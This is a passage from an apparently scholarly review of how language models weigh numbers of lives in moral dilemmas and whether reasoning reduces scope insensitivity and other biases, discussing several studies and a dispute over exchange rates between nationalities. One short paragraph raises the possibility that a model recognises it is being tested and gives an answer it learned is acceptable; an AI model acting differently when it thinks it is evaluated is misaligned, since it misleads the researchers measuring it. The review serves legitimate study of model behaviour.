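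The results for individual models are inconclusive. Groups of GPT-4.1 became more willing to break a rule when that had the better outcome. Groups of Llama 3.3 became more accepting even of some actions with the worst outcomes, which looks like a higher α. The questionnaire varies whether the benefits outweigh the harm, but not how many people benefit, so even a clear rise in its measure of sensitivity to outcomes would not establish a rise in β. On a separate scale, five of the six models became significantly more willing to harm somebody for the greater good, but none showed a significant rise in impartial concern for others.

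### Choosing which group to save

A model's general readiness to act matters less when it must choose between two groups and someone dies either way. *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2025) used 640 such dilemmas, in which a self-driving car's brakes fail. The groups had one to five members and differed in age, gender, fitness or social status. Models either reasoned step by step before choosing or chose first and explained afterwards.

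Samway and colleagues ran one of the few studies to vary both the number of lives and the use of reasoning. They scored how often each model saved the larger group, from 0 (never) to 1 (always), so choosing at random would score about 0.5. The average was 0.64 when models chose first and 0.79 when they reasoned first, so reasoning first roughly doubled the margin above 0.5. The main results combine one-against-two and one-against-five dilemmas, so they don't show whether a bigger difference in numbers had a bigger effect.

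Reasoning could make a model save the larger group more often without raising β, by weakening its other preferences. Suppose that a model prefers doctors to criminals, which adds 2 inside the logistic function when the larger group is doctors and subtracts 2 when it is criminals, while a five-to-one advantage adds 1. The model saves five doctors rather than one criminal 95 per cent of the time, but saves five criminals rather than one doctor only 27 per cent of the time. The average is 61 per cent. If reasoning removes the preference for doctors and leaves β unchanged, the model saves the larger group 73 per cent of the time in both cases.

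Samway and colleagues favour an explanation of this sort, suggesting that models that choose first rely more on associations with demographic traits. The reasons the models gave fit this explanation too. The researchers used another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to sort those reasons into 16 types, eight based on outcomes, such as saving the most lives, and eight based on duties, such as protecting the vulnerable. Its labels agreed fairly well with human labels on a sample (an F1 score of 0.82, where 1 is perfect).

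Models gave more duty-based reasons when they reasoned before choosing than when they explained a choice they had already made. Outcome-based reasons made up about 53 per cent of the reasons in the chains of thought and 62 per cent in the later explanations. According to the abstract, chains of thought favour duty, which is true of several models but not of the average.

So models gave more duty-based reasons in the condition where they saved more people. These results are compatible because the taxonomy counts egalitarianism, the idea that all lives have equal value, as a duty. Models that cited egalitarianism more often also saved the larger group more often. Someone who values a criminal's life as much as a doctor's has a good reason to save five criminals rather than a doctor. Counting outcome-based reasons is therefore a poor way to measure numerical sensitivity, even if a chain of thought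 reveals the real cause of an answer.

Every model gave more outcome-based reasons when the groups were different sizes than when they were equal. This gap was wider in more capable models, as measured by MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. They relied more on outcomes than less capable models did when the groups were unequal, and more on duties when the groups were equal. With both kinds of dilemma combined, capability did not correlate significantly with the type of reason (r = −0.23, p = .22).

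That pattern makes sense, since the number of lives gives no reason to choose between two groups of the same size, and a model has to use some other reason. It suggests that the more capable models adapt their reasons to the numbers, at least to whether one group is larger. It doesn't show that five against one affects their judgments more than two against one. The comparison also varied the model rather than the amount of reasoning.

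In a separate test, Samway and colleagues matched six reasoning models with similar ordinary ones. The ordinary models were prompted to reason step by step, so the test compares two kinds of reasoning. The reasoning model saved the larger group more often in every pair, with an average score of 0.95 against 0.82 (p = .043). Two of the pairs each compared a Qwen model with its reasoning mode off and on. Turning it on raised the scores only from 0.92 to 0.94 and from 0.95 to 1.00, but they had little room to rise.

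The two biggest gains, of 0.29 and 0.25, came from Llama models that DeepSeek had trained to imitate text written by its reasoning model R1, without further reinforcement learning. These gains fit poorly with Samway and colleagues' suggestion that reinforcement learning may have made the reasoning models better at trading off numbers. Training on examples of preferred answers, which is not reasoning training, also raised the scores of all four models that Samway and colleagues tested before and after it. One of them, Tülu 3 70B, rose from 0.80 to 0.88. Two models may therefore differ in how sensitive they are to numbers for reasons unrelated to how long they think.

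### A response curve from 1:10 to 10:1

Measuring β directly requires answers at several ratios, including ones at which acting would sacrifice more people than it saves. *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* has the most useful data of this kind. It tested six vision-language models on nine dilemmas, at seven ratios from 1:10 to 10:1. The models saw each dilemma as text, as a picture containing the text, or as a caption they had written for the picture.

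With text dilemmas, LLaMA-3.2-90B's probability of acting was 0.1 at the worst ratio and 0.6 at the best. Fitting the equation to these values gives an α of −0.9 and a β of 0.57, so the model would be evenly split at a ratio of roughly five to one. With pictures, its probability of acting stayed between 0.30 and 0.35 at every ratio, which gives a similar α of about −0.7 but a β of at most about 0.05.

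LLaVA-v1.6-34B changed in the other way, with α rising sharply while β stayed near zero. Its probability of acting was about 0.1 with text and about 1 with pictures, and the ratio made little difference in either case. An experimenter who used only the five-to-one dilemma would have concluded that pictures make LLaVA utilitarian, although with pictures it would just as readily sacrifice ten people to save one.

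These values of β describe each model's choices across a set of dilemmas. The experiment ran at temperature 0, so a probability of 0.6 means that LLaMA acted in about 60 per cent of the cases at that ratio. Those cases differed in their story and in details such as whether the harm was intended. A model could switch sharply from not acting to acting at a different ratio in each dilemma, and the average would still be a gradual curve. The equation also gives the same probability for five lives against one as for 50 against ten, and the published analysis doesn't test whether the models' choices follow this pattern.

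The paper describes the text answers as deliberate and the picture answers as intuitive, using terms from dual-process theory. But every prompt told the model to answer with only yes or no, so the models produced the steep text curves without first writing out any reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Flash may be an exception, because it can use hidden reasoning before it answers, and the paper doesn't report whether it did. Gemini's sensitivity also held up best with pictures, but Qwen3-VL-32B stayed more consistent than the smaller Qwen model too, so hidden reasoning isn't the only possible explanation. The other models' curves show that a model can respond to numbers in moral dilemmas without writing a chain of thought.

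The captions come closest to a test of written reasoning. Before answering, the model described the scene at length, including the consequences and the moral conflict, and copied out the text in the picture. It then answered from what it had written, without seeing the picture again. The curves were mostly about as steep as with the original text. All six models transcribed the text in these dilemmas with at least 95 per cent accuracy, so they apparently could read the numbers but often failed to use them until they had written them out.

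Writing may have helped as a chain of thought would, by keeping the numbers available to the model. But removing the picture may have helped just as much, by removing whatever was distracting the model. An experimenter could separate these explanations by keeping the picture and comparing immediate answers with answers after reasoning, at all seven ratios.

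## Exchange rates between lives, with and without reasoning

Asking a model to choose between two rescues avoids the reluctance to kill that complicates trolley dilemmas. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) used many such choices to estimate exchange rates, meaning how many lives of one group a model treats as worth one life of another. They found that OpenAI's GPT-4o treated roughly ten American lives as worth one Japanese life.

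Mazeika later wrote in a forum discussion that letting models reason brings the exchange rates "much closer to 1". That would make the models much fairer between groups, but a model can value every nationality equally and still value 200,000 lives barely more than 2,000.

### From choices to utilities

Each prompt describes two possible observations about the world, asks which the model would prefer, and allows only the answer A or B. One option might be that 500 people from Nigeria are saved from terminal illness, and the other that 600 people from Japan are. Mazeika and colleagues asked each question 20 times, ten with the options in each order, and recorded how often the model chose each option, according to the version of their paper presented at NeurIPS 2025.

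Because the choices are noisy, they fitted a random-utility model. It treats the utility of each outcome as a random draw from a bell curve with its own average μ and variance σ², and assumes that the language model picks whichever outcome has the higher draw. The probability of choosing x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The square root is the combined noise of the two outcomes. If the model chooses x 84 per cent of the time, the average utilities differ by one unit of combined noise, and if it chooses x 98 per cent of the time, they differ by about two.

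This puts all the outcomes on one scale without asking the model about every pair. The main experiments covered 500 outcomes and used 8,965 of the 124,750 possible pairs, mostly pairs with similar estimated utilities and few earlier comparisons. For GPT-4o, the fitted utilities correctly predicted 92.0 per cent of its choices on pairs left out of the fitting. For choices generated by coin flips, the figure was 50.3 per cent.

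Mazeika and colleagues then fitted a separate curve for each group of people,

U = a + b ln N,

where N is the number saved. (Their paper uses the letters a and b the other way round.) They chose a logarithm because it fitted well. In the forum discussion, Mazeika said that nothing in the method forces the utilities into this shape. However, the team dropped any group whose utilities fitted the curve badly, so the good fits are partly a result of selection. The fit they display also concerns years of healthy life for particular individuals, from about a tenth of a year to ten years, rather than large numbers of lives.

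### What a logarithmic curve implies

If b is 0.5, going from 1 life to 10 adds 0.5 × ln 10, or about 1.15, to the utility. Going from 100,000 lives to 1,000,000 adds the same amount, although it saves 900,000 more people instead of nine.

If these utilities also applied to gambles, the model would choose saving 2,000 people for certain over an even chance of saving either one person or a million, even though the gamble saves about 500,000 people on average. Taking a as zero, the certain rescue has a utility of 3.8, while the gamble has an average utility of only 3.5.

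Choices between rescues that are sure to succeed can't show that value grows this slowly, though. A model could value lives in exact proportion to their number but misjudge every total by some random percentage, so that it confuses 100 with 120 as easily as 100,000 with 120,000. Its choices would depend only on the ratio of the two numbers, so the fitting procedure would give it a logarithmic curve, just as it would for a model that values each additional life less.

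Gambles over lives would distinguish the two models. Mazeika and colleagues tested gambles and found that more capable language models' utility for a gamble came close to the average utility of its possible outcomes, but the gambles they describe involve money and elections, not lives.

The utilities also have no natural zero, because adding ten to all of them leaves every choice the same. An elasticity is a percentage change, so it would depend on where the researcher put the zero. Therefore, b is the only measure of numerical sensitivity that the curve provides.

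### Favouritism and numerical sensitivity

Suppose that the curves for Japanese and American lives have the same slope b. Two rescues are equally good when a_J + b ln N_J = a_A + b ln N_A, so

exchange rate = N_A / N_J = exp((a_J − a_A) / b).

If the difference in a is 1.15 and b is 0.5, the exchange rate is about 10, the rate Mazeika and colleagues reported for GPT-4o. Ten Americans then count as much as one Japanese person, and 10,000 Americans as much as 1,000 Japanese people.

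A model that valued lives in proportion to their number, but gave each Japanese life ten times the weight, would also have an exchange rate of 10. So a rate of 10 is evidence of favouritism, but it can't be used to tell whether a model is scope insensitive.

If the slopes differ, the exchange rate changes with the number of lives. If the American slope is 0.6 and the Japanese slope remains 0.5, one Japanese life is worth 6.8 American lives, but 1,000 Japanese lives are worth about 2,150 American lives. Mazeika and colleagues combine comparisons in both directions into a single rate for each pair of groups, which can hide a difference like this.

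### The unpublished reasoning results

In the forum discussion, Mazeika wrote that his team would soon update the paper with results showing that reasoning tokens, the pieces of text that make up a model's chain of thought, bring the exchange rates much closer to 1. He did not say which models the team had tested, how it had made them reason, or how large the change was.

The NeurIPS version doesn't include these results. It lists no reasoning-trained models, and its standard prompt still allows only A or B as an answer. Mazeika and colleagues checked whether the utilities stayed stable across changes to the language, spelling, question wording and option labels, but they did not vary the amount of reasoning. Nobody else seems to have published exchange rates for the same model with reasoning on and off, so for now the claim rests on one sentence from someone who was in a good position to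 know.

Even if the claim is right, it could mean different things for numerical sensitivity, because the exchange rate depends on the difference in a divided by b. The table shows invented cases, and its last column gives the chance that the model prefers saving ten people to saving one person from the same group, if the combined noise is 1.

| Case | a_J − a_A | b | American lives per Japanese life | Prefers ten lives to one |
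|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct mode | 1.15 | 0.5 | 10 | 88% |
| Reasoning reduces favouritism | 0.20 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 88% |
| Reasoning raises numerical sensitivity | 1.15 | 2.84 | 1.5 | over 99.9% |
| Reasoning only halves the noise | 2.30 | 1.0 | 10 | 99% |

A fall in the exchange rate from 10 to 1.5 could mean that reasoning removed most of the favouritism and left b unchanged. The model would then be fairer between nationalities but as insensitive to numbers as before. Alternatively, the favouritism could have remained while b rose almost sixfold, so that the numbers usually outweighed the favouritism.

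Reduced favouritism seems the more likely explanation. Mazeika and colleagues note that GPT-4o may deny preferring one country's people to another's if asked outright. Before it chooses, a model that reasons can write down that nationality shouldn't matter. Samway and colleagues suggest something similar for dilemmas about self-driving cars, where models that chose without reasoning seemed to rely more on demographic traits.

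Reasoning might also lead a model to adopt the rule that all lives are equal, so it should save the larger group. That rule gives an exchange rate of 1 and very consistent answers. But a model that follows it prefers saving 2,001 lives over 2,000 as firmly as it prefers saving 200,000 over 2,000.

### Why b can rise when values stay the same

Like β in the equation for trolley dilemmas, b depends on both how consistently a model answers and how it values lives. Multiplying every μ and σ by the same number doesn't change the predicted choices, so researchers have to fix the scale of the utilities by convention, such as by setting the noise to 1.

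In the last row of the table, reasoning halves the noise, so the fitted b doubles. The exchange rate stays at 10 because the difference in a also doubles. A change in noise alone therefore can't explain a shift in exchange rates towards 1, but it could easily produce a spurious rise in b.

Reasoning might reduce the noise that comes from the order of the options. When GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it answered A whichever option came first, though it consistently chose $10,000 over the car and the car over $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues interpret the repeated A as indifference, and they show that averaging over both orders, which turns such answers into an even split, makes the utilities fit better. But if some of these answers come from haste rather than indifference, reasoning would replace them with definite choices, and all the differences in utility would grow.

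To correct for this, researchers could measure lives against something else, such as money. If ten lives were worth twenty times as much money as one life in direct mode, and fifty times as much after reasoning, lower noise couldn't explain the change. The experiments on terminal illness included sums of money to help calibrate the scale. But according to Mazeika, the models ranked nearly all of those sums below the rescues, so the sums can't be used to price lives.

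Estimating utilities from a small share of the possible pairs introduces further errors. A pseudonymous critic who reran the experiments with the released code found cases where the estimates ranked $600,000 above $800,000. The critic doubted that any model would choose the smaller sum if asked directly. Mazeika replied that such errors mostly disappear when a researcher asks about every pair, which requires more queries. Estimating b from a small share of pairs can therefore make a model seem confused about numbers when the error is in the estimate.

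### Good news or the worth of a life

The critic's main objection is that the prompts measure how welcome a piece of news is, not what a life is worth. Suppose a model is told that somebody in Nigeria has been saved from malaria. Malaria is common there, so the surprise is the rescue, and the news is good. In the United States, the surprise would be that an American had malaria at all, which may mean there has been an outbreak. A model could therefore prefer the Nigerian news without valuing a Nigerian life more.

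To test this, the critic rewrote each option to also state who would die. For example, in one option 600 Christians are saved and 500 Muslims die, and in the other 500 Muslims are saved and 600 Christians die. With the new wording, GPT-4o's exchange rate fell from 6.2 American lives per Japanese life to 1.7, and its rate between Christians and atheists fell from 5.9 to 1.4. The model still ranked Nigerian, Japanese and American lives in the same order, so some favouritism may remain. The critic did not vary the amount of reasoning.

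Mazeika answered that the team had intended the options as news that updates a model's beliefs about the world, and had not designed them to be mutually exclusive. He added that people everywhere die of terminal illnesses, so such an illness, unlike a case of malaria, is not evidence of anything unusual about a country. He also said that specifying people "who would otherwise die" hardly changed the results. Later he argued that the prompts did clearly imply a choice between two groups. The critic found this hard to reconcile with his earlier answer, and asked why, if the prompts already implied the choice, stating it explicitly had changed the exchange rates so much.

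The critic has the stronger argument about the size of the rates. One rate falls from 6.2 to 1.7 when the prompt states the consequences more fully, so it is not a stable fact about how a model values lives. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge in the NeurIPS version that each model can make its own background assumptions about the world, although they report little distortion in practice.

They also found that the utilities correlate strongly across different wordings of the question. But a strong correlation can coexist with a large change in exchange rates, so this is weaker support than it seems. For example, if b is 0.5 and the options are rescues of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 people from each of two countries, a new wording that cut the exchange rate from 10 to 1.5 would still leave a correlation of 0.94 between the old and new utilities. This is because most of the variation in utility comes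 from the number of people saved.

Rewording the question to state the consequences moved the exchange rates most of the way to 1 without any chain of thought. Reasoning may therefore help a model realize that the people it doesn't choose will die, rather than improve the values it applies. An experimenter could test this by turning reasoning on and off with the critic's wording. If this explanation is right, reasoning should make less difference there, because the model has less to work out.

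The objection also applies to numerical sensitivity. Doctors save people from serious illness every day. News that they have saved 1,000 may be hardly more welcome than news that they have saved 100, because both could describe an ordinary week. A low b might therefore reflect how little the news changes the model's beliefs about the world, even if the model values every life equally.

### Fast values and slow values

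Mazeika suggested viewing the exchange rates without and with reasoning as a model's System 1 and System 2 values, respectively. He agreed with the critic that a model has no single utility function. In his view, how highly a model rates an outcome depends on how much computation it can use to consider everything relevant.

This reading assumes that the model uses its extra computation to weigh the outcomes, but it could also use it to recognise that it is being tested. A question that sets one nationality against another looks a lot like a check for prejudice, and a model that notices this may give the answer it has learned is acceptable. An exchange rate close to 1 produced with reasoning might then be as fragile as the equal shares in Lukk's funding experiment, which became less equal when different stories disguised the comparison.

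In October 2025, another writer applied a similar method to newer models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 Fast. The reported results compare different models, not reasoning and direct modes of the same model. They also show a further problem with the method, which is that an exchange rate can evidently depend on a label's connotations as well as on the people it refers to. In Claude Haiku 4.5's results, "undocumented immigrants" had the highest value of any category in the set and "illegal aliens" had almost the lowest, although the two terms describe largely the same people.

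The update prompted a dispute about whether values in direct mode matter. One commenter argued that any future system deciding who lives or dies would almost certainly reason first, and would also have memory and other abilities that could change its judgments. They took Mazeika to mean that the favouritism disappears with reasoning, which is more than he claimed. Another commenter replied that the most likely uses were in war and healthcare, where decisions are urgent and hard cases should go to a human anyway, so operators would have little reason to pay for reasoning. The first commenter answered that reasoning models were already very cheap and better at almost everything, and expected hospitals and armies to switch to them quickly.

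Reasoning is getting cheaper, which supports the first commenter's view, at least for explicit decisions about whom to save. But models can also affect people's lives in tasks that aren't presented as such decisions, such as ranking requests for help or cutting a long report on a famine to one page. When shortening the report, a model could reason at length about the format without considering how many people are starving. The values it shows when it answers without reasoning might then still shape what it leaves out, if preferences measured in hypothetical choices guide its behaviour at all.

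## Which other biases reasoning reduces and which it leaves

Few studies vary both the number of lives at stake and the amount of reasoning, but researchers have measured several other biases in language models with and without reasoning. These experiments can suggest which kinds of error reasoning tends to correct, though they apply to scope insensitivity only by analogy because none of them varied the number of lives.

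One explanation is that reasoning corrects errors that a calculation can expose, but does less to correct errors about which considerations should count. Suppose a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people immediately answer that the ball costs 10 cents. The bat would then cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20, so anyone who adds up the prices can find the mistake. But someone who judges a stranger too harshly because the room smells bad can't find that mistake by doing arithmetic.

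To avoid scope insensitivity, a model has to give weight to the number of lives and then multiply by it. The multiplication is easy, so if the explanation is right, reasoning should help only when it leads the model to give the number more weight.

### Problems with one right answer

According to Kraishan's *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026), Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski reported in 2023 that the intuitive errors earlier GPT models made on reasoning puzzles weakened or vanished in ChatGPT. These puzzles have right answers, so the result fits the explanation. But the study compares different models, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from reasoning. Kraishan reads the result as an early sign that the training that turns a language model into an assistant also changes its biases.

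More reasoning can introduce errors even into a trivial sum. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, asked models to count the fruits in prompts such as "You have an apple and an orange", with up to five irrelevant statements about probabilities added. The answer was always two. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy fell to between 85 and 90 per cent as the researchers asked for more. When the irrelevant material was computer code instead, its accuracy fell to about 80 per cent.

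With five irrelevant statements, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 70 per cent in its shortest responses to 30 per cent in its longest. This is the study's most dramatic figure, but it is weaker evidence because the researchers did not control the length of these responses, and a model may write more because it is already having trouble with the problem. When the researchers set the amount of reasoning, R1 showed no such fall, and OpenAI's o3 was also fairly stable.

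Although the error was checkable, the models made it because they failed to decide which information was relevant. In their chains of thought, they often considered the simple answer and then returned to the irrelevant statements, as if they had to use every detail in the prompt. Arithmetic wasn't the difficulty, since accuracy on ordinary arithmetic tests stayed high with extended reasoning.

Gema and colleagues found a similar pattern when models predicted students' grades from facts about their lives. Study hours had the strongest correlation with the real grades, at 0.73, but the longer Claude Opus 4 reasoned, the less its predictions followed study hours and the more they followed sleep and stress. Longer reasoning might likewise make a model's response to a charity appeal depend less on the number of children, because the model can also discuss every name, age and story.

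Showing the model examples of other students and their grades largely corrected the problem. This fits Marks and Vollberg's finding that models' ratings follow amounts more closely when the models see several amounts together. For spending decisions, including a few worked comparisons in the prompt may help more than asking the model to think longer.

Models can also overlook an error that a simple check would reveal. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) tested how four models judged sources, some of which reported impossible statistics. Every model scored those sources within 0.03 of sources with valid statistics, whether thinking was on or off. The models did respond to whether a source described its methods plausibly, and in three of the four this effect was larger with thinking on, though sometimes only slightly.

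A defender of the explanation could plausibly reply that the models never tried to check the statistics. If so, reasoning corrects a checkable error only when the model tries to check for it. The same may be true of scope insensitivity, since a model shown only one number of lives has no particular reason to compare its answer with the one it would give for a different number.

### Unpleasant stories before a moral choice

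Reasoning has also greatly reduced a bias that calculation can't reveal. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) placed short, unrelated stories before moral choices, such as whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run. In a pleasant story, you have a quiet breakfast with the newspaper; in a neutral one, you untangle your hair after a party; and in an unpleasant one, a drunk man who smells of urine grabs your sleeve at a railway station.

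Their largest effect was in the small model Llama 3.2 3B. In easy cases, where one option was clearly better, its probability of choosing the better option fell from 96 per cent with no story to 67 per cent after unpleasant stories. It also fell to 76 per cent after neutral stories, so more than two thirds of the drop came from having any story at all.

The test of reasoning used only Qwen3-4B and 50 easy cases. The table gives the average probability that it chose the better option.

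| Story before the choice | Direct mode | Reasoning mode |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.5% | 99.4% |
| Pleasant | 99.3% | 99.4% |
| Neutral | 99.4% | 99.4% |
| Unpleasant | 88.0% | 98.2% |

Reasoning cut the gap between neutral and unpleasant stories from 11.3 percentage points to 1.2. This doesn't fit the explanation well, because recognising that a smelly stranger has no bearing on a road accident means deciding what to weigh. The reduction may not extend to hard cases, where both options break a moral rule. In those dilemmas, unpleasant stories lowered Qwen's direct-mode figure by 5.5 points compared with neutral ones, but Shaw and colleagues did not repeat the test with reasoning.

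Telling Qwen to ignore morally irrelevant context had much of the same effect as reasoning. Without any reasoning, the instruction cut the gap in the full set of easy cases from 12.7 points to 2.8. It did not help every model, and it slightly widened the gap for Google's Gemma 3 4B. Perhaps Qwen already had a rule against being swayed by such context, and either the instruction or the chain of thought was enough to make it apply the rule.

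Even so, Qwen's chains of thought used the stories as evidence. In one, it wrote, "The user's previous experience with the roommate might influence their decision." Qwen was predicting what somebody in a bad mood would do, which is an understandable reading of the prompt's question, "Which of the following would you do?" A model that reasons this way about charity could predict people's donations correctly and neglect numbers as they do.

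### Consequences, suffering and family ties

Details that are more plausibly relevant to morality seem to keep most of their influence when a model reasons. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) rewrote 302 dilemmas in which one option breaks a rule such as "do not kill". Each dilemma was rewritten in up to three ways: one version stated the benefits of breaking the rule, another described the victims' suffering vividly, and the third replaced a stranger with somebody close, such as a family member. The number of people and the main outcomes stayed the same.

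The main study tested 22 models with reasoning off. Sauter and Schirmer then retested GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-8B with reasoning on. The table shows how many percentage points each change added to a model's probability of breaking the rule.

| Change to the dilemma | GPT-5.1, direct | GPT-5.1, reasoning | Qwen3-8B, direct | Qwen3-8B, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits stated | 5.3 | 6.2 | 17.5 | 11.6 |
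| Suffering described | 3.7 | 3.1 | 6.8 | 6.3 |
| Somebody close | 4.7 | 3.3 | 6.1 | 5.1 |

They conclude that reasoning makes only a marginal difference. Most of the differences are below 1.5 points, but GPT-5.1's effects were small to begin with. Its response to a close relationship fell by 1.4 points, which is 30 per cent of the original effect. They give no margins of error for these figures, so that fall could be due to chance.

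Qwen's response to stated benefits changed most, falling when reasoning was on. The next table shows that reasoning hardly increased Qwen's probability of breaking the rule in the original dilemmas. This suggests that the response didn't fall because Qwen was already working out the benefits of breaking the rule for itself, since that should have made it break the rule more often in those dilemmas too.

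| Change to the dilemma | GPT-5.1, original | GPT-5.1, rewritten | Qwen3-8B, original | Qwen3-8B, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits stated | +1.6 | +2.5 | +0.3 | −5.4 |
| Suffering described | +0.2 | −0.4 | +1.0 | +0.4 |
| Somebody close | +0.6 | −0.8 | +0.8 | −0.2 |

Reasoning left Qwen's answers to the original dilemmas almost unchanged on average, but made it less willing to break a rule when the prompt spelled out the benefits. The number of people saved is one such benefit, so in dilemmas where saving more people requires breaking a rule, reasoning could make a model less sensitive to numbers by strengthening its commitment to the rule. GPT-5.1 moved slightly in the other direction, and two models are too few to show which pattern is more common. These results are also averages, so opposite effects on different dilemmas could cancel out.

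The small changes fit the explanation, since no calculation determines how much more a brother counts than a stranger. But favouring a brother may not be a mistake. Many moral views permit it, so a model could reason well and keep the preference.

### Anchoring and framing

Kraishan made the most direct test of whether more thinking reduces bias. It used 30 management scenarios, five for each of six biases, and seven models from four families. Each scenario came in a plain version and a version designed to trigger the bias. For anchoring, for instance, the second version included an irrelevant number, which in people pulls estimates towards it. The score was

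s = k × (average answer in the second version − average answer in the plain version) / (n − 1),

where n is the number of points on the answer scale and k is 1 or −1, chosen so that a positive score means a shift in the direction that people show.

Reasoning did not reduce these shifts. On average they were 0.031 larger in reasoning models than in their non-reasoning counterparts (95% confidence interval −0.010 to 0.074). The average shift without reasoning was about a quarter of the scale in most families, so the interval includes reductions of at most about 4 per cent. Two of the four comparisons were between the same model with reasoning on and off (Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.1), and the other two were between different models.

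However, the models reasoned only modestly. Kraishan allowed up to 8,192 tokens, but Claude used about 620 on average at that limit, and GPT-5.1 used about 117 whatever the limit was. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 used more, but they largely ignored the limits, and their reasoning could not be turned off. The study therefore gives little evidence about models that reason for many pages.

Of the six biases, only anchoring went in the same direction as in humans, with an average score of 0.163. Thinking did not reliably reduce it. Telling models to restate every number in the prompt before answering lowered the score by 0.015, or about 9 per cent, but this was not quite statistically significant (p = .057). That anchoring persisted fits the explanation, because no calculation shows how far an estimate should move away from an irrelevant number.

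Anchoring also complicates the measurement of numerical sensitivity. A model might name a larger budget for 200,000 victims than for 2,000 simply because the prompt contains a larger number, even if it gives the extra lives no weight. An experimenter could check for this by holding the number of victims fixed and adding an irrelevant number of the same size, such as a case reference of 2,000 or 200,000. If the budget still rises with the reference number, part of the apparent sensitivity to the number of victims is anchoring.

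The framing results are harder to interpret. In a classic framing effect, people judge a programme that saves 200 out of 600 people more favourably than one in which 400 of the 600 die. Subtraction shows that the two are the same, so reasoning should help. According to Kraishan, Knipper and colleagues found that the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B resisted framing better, but showed no comparable gain on other biases.

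In Kraishan's test, all seven models shifted in the opposite direction to people, with an average score of −0.336, and more thinking did not reduce the shift. The researchers who built the benchmark found instead that models shared the human biases. The benchmark reverses the answer scale in some prompts, so a mistake in undoing the reversal could also give every model's score the wrong sign. Kraishan reports applying the correction as the benchmark specifies and has released the data, so others can check.

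The scores for loss aversion, the tendency to mind losses more than equal gains, may count some correct behaviour as bias. Kraishan suggests that the models' large reversal, −0.586 on average, is what a chooser who maximises expected value would produce. But the score measures bias only if the two versions of a scenario call for the same answer. If someone calculating carefully would answer them differently, there is no reason to expect thinking to reduce that difference.

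### Choosing inaction twice

Omission bias is the tendency to judge harm caused by acting more harshly than equal harm caused by doing nothing. In rescue decisions, a model with this bias may let people die whom it could have saved. Using 13 pairs of dilemmas, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) found that the bias was stronger in language models than in people. *OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) extended their method to 218 pairs and eight models.

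In one pair of scenarios, a driver has hit a deer, which lies suffering in the road, and a friend knows how to kill it humanely. In the first version, the friend is waiting for instructions, and the question is whether to tell the friend to kill it. In the second, the friend is about to kill it, and the question is whether to stop the friend. A model that favors ending the deer's suffering should answer yes and then no. A model that answers no both times lets the deer suffer in the first version and lets it be killed in the second, so it seems to be biased toward inaction. Those answers are inconsistent, which is a mistake whether or not killing the deer is right.

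The models answered no both times in 6 to 55 per cent of the pairs. These rates are higher than they would be for moral dilemmas in general, because Lee and colleagues kept only dilemmas on which a language model, playing five kinds of moral philosopher, reached opposite conclusions. The average was about 17 per cent in random samples from the full set, compared with 30 per cent for the dilemmas they kept.

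Prompting the model to reason step by step, or to state a moral principle before applying it, lowered the average rate of omission bias and made consistent pairs of answers more common. Both prompts also produced more pairs in which the model answered yes twice, so they partly replaced a preference for inaction with a preference for action. The study did not compare reasoning-trained models with ordinary ones.

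Two other prompts that asked for several steps of reasoning increased the average bias. Both had the model give a tentative answer first. One then had it argue for the opposite, and the other had it imagine the version with the default reversed. Lee and colleagues suggest that an early "no" leads the model to rationalise inaction. If answering first has this effect, Raiyan's donation format, which puts the amount before the explanation, may have prevented any benefit from reasoning. Alternatively, arguing for the opposite could make a model less certain, and an uncertain model may fall back on "no".

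Some of the apparent omission bias could come from a tendency to answer "no", since "no" always means inaction in these dilemmas. GPT-4o-mini seemed to have the opposite tendency, toward answering "yes", in Himmelreich's trolley tests.

A smaller omission bias would not by itself make a model more sensitive to numbers. In the equation for trolley dilemmas, it would raise α, the readiness to act, but not β, the sensitivity to numbers. To test whether reasoning also raises β, an experimenter would need to vary the number of lives in the same pairs.

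### Where scope insensitivity fits

Some results don't fit the calculation explanation. Reasoning didn't help with two numerical tasks, since models became less accurate at a trivial count and still missed impossible statistics. It also reduced biases that aren't calculation errors, nearly removing the effect of unpleasant stories and lowering omission bias. If Mazeika is right that reasoning brings exchange rates between nationalities close to 1, that is another exception, because nationality bias is about what to weigh.

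A better account may be that reasoning helps when it brings up a consideration that settles the question and that the model already accepts. This can be a calculation or a familiar rule, such as that nationality or a bad smell should make no difference. Reasoning does little when no such consideration is available, and it can do harm when the prompt contains tempting but irrelevant material. This account is looser than the original and could fit almost any result after the fact. To test it, researchers would have to say in advance which consideration should settle each case.

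The rule that every life counts equally is enough to decide between rescues, which may be why models in the experiments by Samway and colleagues saved the larger group more often when they reasoned first. The rule helps much less with spending decisions because it doesn't specify how much one life is worth, so a model can fall back on whatever sum seems customary.

A simple equation shows how strong the pull of a customary sum can be. Let M be that sum, k the value of one life or one bird, and w the weight on the number at stake:

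ln V = (1 − w) ln M + w ln(kN).

The elasticity is then w. Suppose M is $80 and each bird is worth 4 cents, so 2,000 birds are worth $80 on either basis. The proportional value of 200,000 birds would be $8,000. Their valuation is $800 if w is 0.5, and $88, the average offer in the bird study, if w is 0.02. Perfect arithmetic would not change these figures unless w rose.

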